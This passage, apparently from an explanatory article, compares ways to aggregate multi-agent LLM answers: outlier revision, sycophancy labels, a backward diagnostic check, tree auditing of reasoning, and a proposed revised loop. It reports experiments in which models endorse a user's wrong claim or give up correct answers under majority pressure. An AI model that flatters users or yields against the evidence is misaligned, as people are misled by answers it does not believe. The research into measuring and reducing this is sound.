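The method was at most two points more accurate than the vote in these tests, and the three smallest differences could be chance. It more clearly saved computation, using between 21% and 70% as many tokens. Yoa and colleagues did not test a leader that reconsiders without hearing from a critic, so some of the improvement over one agent may come from the extra attempts.

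This method misses confident mistakes. On MATH-500, 85.5% of answers in the highest confidence band were right, so about one in seven was wrong and was never challenged. Yoa and colleagues argue that forcing a debate on these questions would rarely help, because critics running on the same model share its blind spots and tend to confirm its answer. With GPT-4.1-mini, a stricter threshold raised the share of questions that led to a consultation from 21% to 43%, but accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.1%.

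An outlier-revision program could use the same test and prompt an agent to revise only if its answer is far from the others and it is unsure. This would leave a confident dissenter alone whether it is right or wrong.

### Labelling agreeable peers

Another remedy is to warn agents about peers that agree too easily. In the experiment in *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), a user claims that a wrong answer to an MMLU question is right. Six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each decide whether the user is correct. They then see one another's one-word verdicts and can change their own over several rounds.

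Before the experiment, Kasprova and colleagues measured each model's sycophancy on 250 other questions. One measure was how often a model endorsed the user's wrong claim after choosing a different answer when asked neutrally. They ranked the models by score and labeled each one, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". Each model saw its peers' labels next to their verdicts.

Accuracy fell during the discussion without labels and rose with them. Labels based on how the models behaved on their own worked best, raising the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Scores from practice discussions also helped, but less. The weakest model, Llama-3B, gained 22 points. Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14 points from the same labels on 15 new subjects.

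Labels would probably help less in other settings than these gains suggest. The user was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt also described the labels as a record of how often each agent had supported "the user's incorrect stance", which hints at the right verdict. Random labels with the same hint gave more mixed results, including losses for some models in some subjects, so the rankings themselves probably helped. A test in which the user is sometimes right would better show whether the labels improve agents' judgement or just make them reject more claims.

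The scores also measure how readily a model gives way to a user, not to other agents. For outlier revision, a designer would need to know how far each agent moves towards a group. The test with a false group mean could measure this. If all the agents were copies of one model, the labels would be useless because they would all be the same.

### Checking against something other than the group

Outlier revision treats distance from the group as a sign of error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agents Disagree* that measuring distance from the pool's average or majority rewards conformity and penalises the rare agent that is right when most are wrong. They instead compare each agent with a separate calculation.

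Their test uses medical diagnosis. Five agents, which run on one model with different prompts, reason from a patient's symptoms to a probability for each disease. The separate calculation works backwards, from each disease to the symptoms it would cause:

R(disease) ∝ P(findings | disease) · P(disease | background).

Suppose a patient's background makes flu four times as likely as pneumonia, but the patient's findings appear in 40% of pneumonia cases and only 5% of flu cases. Multiplying the two probabilities for each disease gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for flu and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 for pneumonia, so pneumonia is twice as likely. A language model supplies the estimates, so this check can also be wrong.

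Chen and colleagues then measure how far each agent's probabilities F are from R, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D = ½ · KL(F ‖ M) + ½ · KL(R ‖ M).

M is the average of F and R, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. D is zero when F and R are identical. Each agent's weight is proportional to e^(−5D), so an agent with a D of 0.1 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with a D of 0.4. R also has a small weight in the final diagnosis.

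The table shows accuracy on the cases where the five agents disagreed. The middle columns use the same formula with two different reference points, the agents' own average and the backward check.

| Model | Best voting rule | Weighted by closeness to the agents' average | Weighted by closeness to the backward check | Backward check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.1% | 48.1% | 52.8% | 40.9% |
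| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 50.6% | 50.3% | 53.9% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 30.6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 41.0% | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.4% | 48.4% | 52.3% | 36.6% |

Favouring agents close to the average never beat the best voting rule, which supports the objection. The backward check was less accurate than voting when used alone, but it improved the result by 1.2 to 4.7 points because it made different mistakes. When it and the agents' most common answer were both wrong, they named the same disease in 20% to 41% of cases, compared with 59% to 77% for an extra agent that reasoned in the ordinary direction.

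The gain over all cases, including those where the agents agreed, was 0.6 to 1.6 points. The evidence comes from one set of artificial cases with 49 possible diseases, and the agents never read one another's answers. The method also needs a fixed list of options and two extra model steps per case. An estimate of a weight or a price would need a different check, such as repeating the calculation from other facts.

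### Comparing the evidence where agents part ways

Yang and colleagues look for evidence in the agents' reasoning. Their program splits each agent's response into steps and merges steps that mean roughly the same thing. This produces a tree in which agents share a path while they agree and branch off where they don't. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with the better reasoning.

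If nine agents make the same mistake, they share one branch, so the auditor reads their argument once instead of nine times. The auditor still has access to the number of agents supporting each branch. Yang and colleagues therefore train it on examples in which the correct branch sometimes has more support and sometimes less, so that it learns not to rely on the count.

They tested the auditor on questions where the majority was right and on questions where only a minority was right. The table gives its accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC).

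| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judging whole responses | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Audit of the tree | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether the audit beats a vote depends on how often the minority is correct. On GSM8K, the audit recovered 65% of correct minorities and lost 2.7% of correct majorities, so it beats a vote if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, the threshold is about one for every ten.

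Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the audit was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a vote. The gain shrank to 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K when the agents ran on a stronger model, because the vote was already right more than 92% of the time. Excluding the earlier discussion, the audit used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the model judging whole responses.

The result is harder to interpret for two reasons. Training the auditor requires questions with known answers, which contested topics don't have. The auditor may also solve the problem itself when several branches survive to the end, so it may have recovered some answers by working them out again instead of comparing evidence.

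### A revised outlier loop

In the basic loop, the outlier must give a new number immediately, and the other agents never have to respond to its reasons. In the version below, the outlier first gives its evidence, which all the agents then consider. This version omits confidence weights because models state their confidence unreliably without training for it, and it omits sycophancy labels because copies of one model would all have the same label.

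| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Every agent answers alone and gives reasons. The program stores the answers and their median. | Tested in part. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 readily adopted a verdict it read before giving its own. |
| 2. The program marks a distant answer as a dispute, not as an error. | Inference from the finding by Chen and colleagues that closeness to the average is a poor guide. |
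| 3. The outlier sets out its evidence. It doesn't see the group's number and doesn't give a new one. | Inference. Yoa and colleagues tested objections without answers, but on a leading agent that was unsure. |
| 4. One agent from the majority does the same. Every agent reads both arguments, without names or a count of supporters. | Inference. In the closest test, by Yang and colleagues, a trained auditor compared the arguments. |
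| 5. If the question allows it, a separate calculation checks both answers. | Tested by Chen and colleagues for diagnosis, in a single round without discussion. |
| 6. Every agent privately keeps or changes its number. | Tested in ordinary debates, with mixed results. |
| 7. The loop ends after one exchange. If the answers are still far apart, the program reports the median together with the dissenting answer and its reasons. | Inference. Delphi and ProofAgent Harness also allow lasting dissent, but the effect of recording it on accuracy is untested here. |
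| 8. On questions with known answers, the designer compares the result with the median from step 1. | A test of the loop, not a remedy. |

The panel that answered 40, 42, 44, 46 and 88 had a stored median of 44. Suppose the true weight is 40 kilograms and the outlier copied 88 from a label in pounds. In step 3, the outlier writes that the label reads 88. The majority mentions in its argument that the label is in pounds, so the outlier can convert its figure and answer 40. The median then moves to 42, which is closer to the true weight.

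Now suppose the question asks for the weight of two crates, and only the outlier noticed the second. The other agents never learn this in the basic loop. In the revised loop, they read about the second crate and can double their estimates to 80, 84, 88 and 92, which would raise the median to 88. If neither side persuades the other, the panel reports 44 and records the dissenting estimate of 88, showing readers that the answer is disputed.

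The main risk is in step 4. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, nearly all lone agents with a right answer gave it up after reading four responses that supported wrong answers. The revised loop gives each side only one argument. That should reduce the pressure to follow the majority, but one persuasive wrong argument could still convince every agent. A trained auditor might resist such an argument better, but training it would require collecting questions.

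The revised loop also takes more model calls. With five agents and one outlier, it needs five first answers, two statements of evidence and five final answers, for a total of 12 calls before any separate check. A fair test would therefore compare it with the stored median, the median of 12 independent answers, and five agents that each revise alone.

Average error alone could hide damage to correct minorities. The designer should also count the outliers that started closer to the truth than the stored median but ended up further away. Counting those that started further from the truth than the median and ended up closer shows how many the loop corrected. If the revised answers are no more accurate than the stored median, the panel can report that median and skip the discussion.
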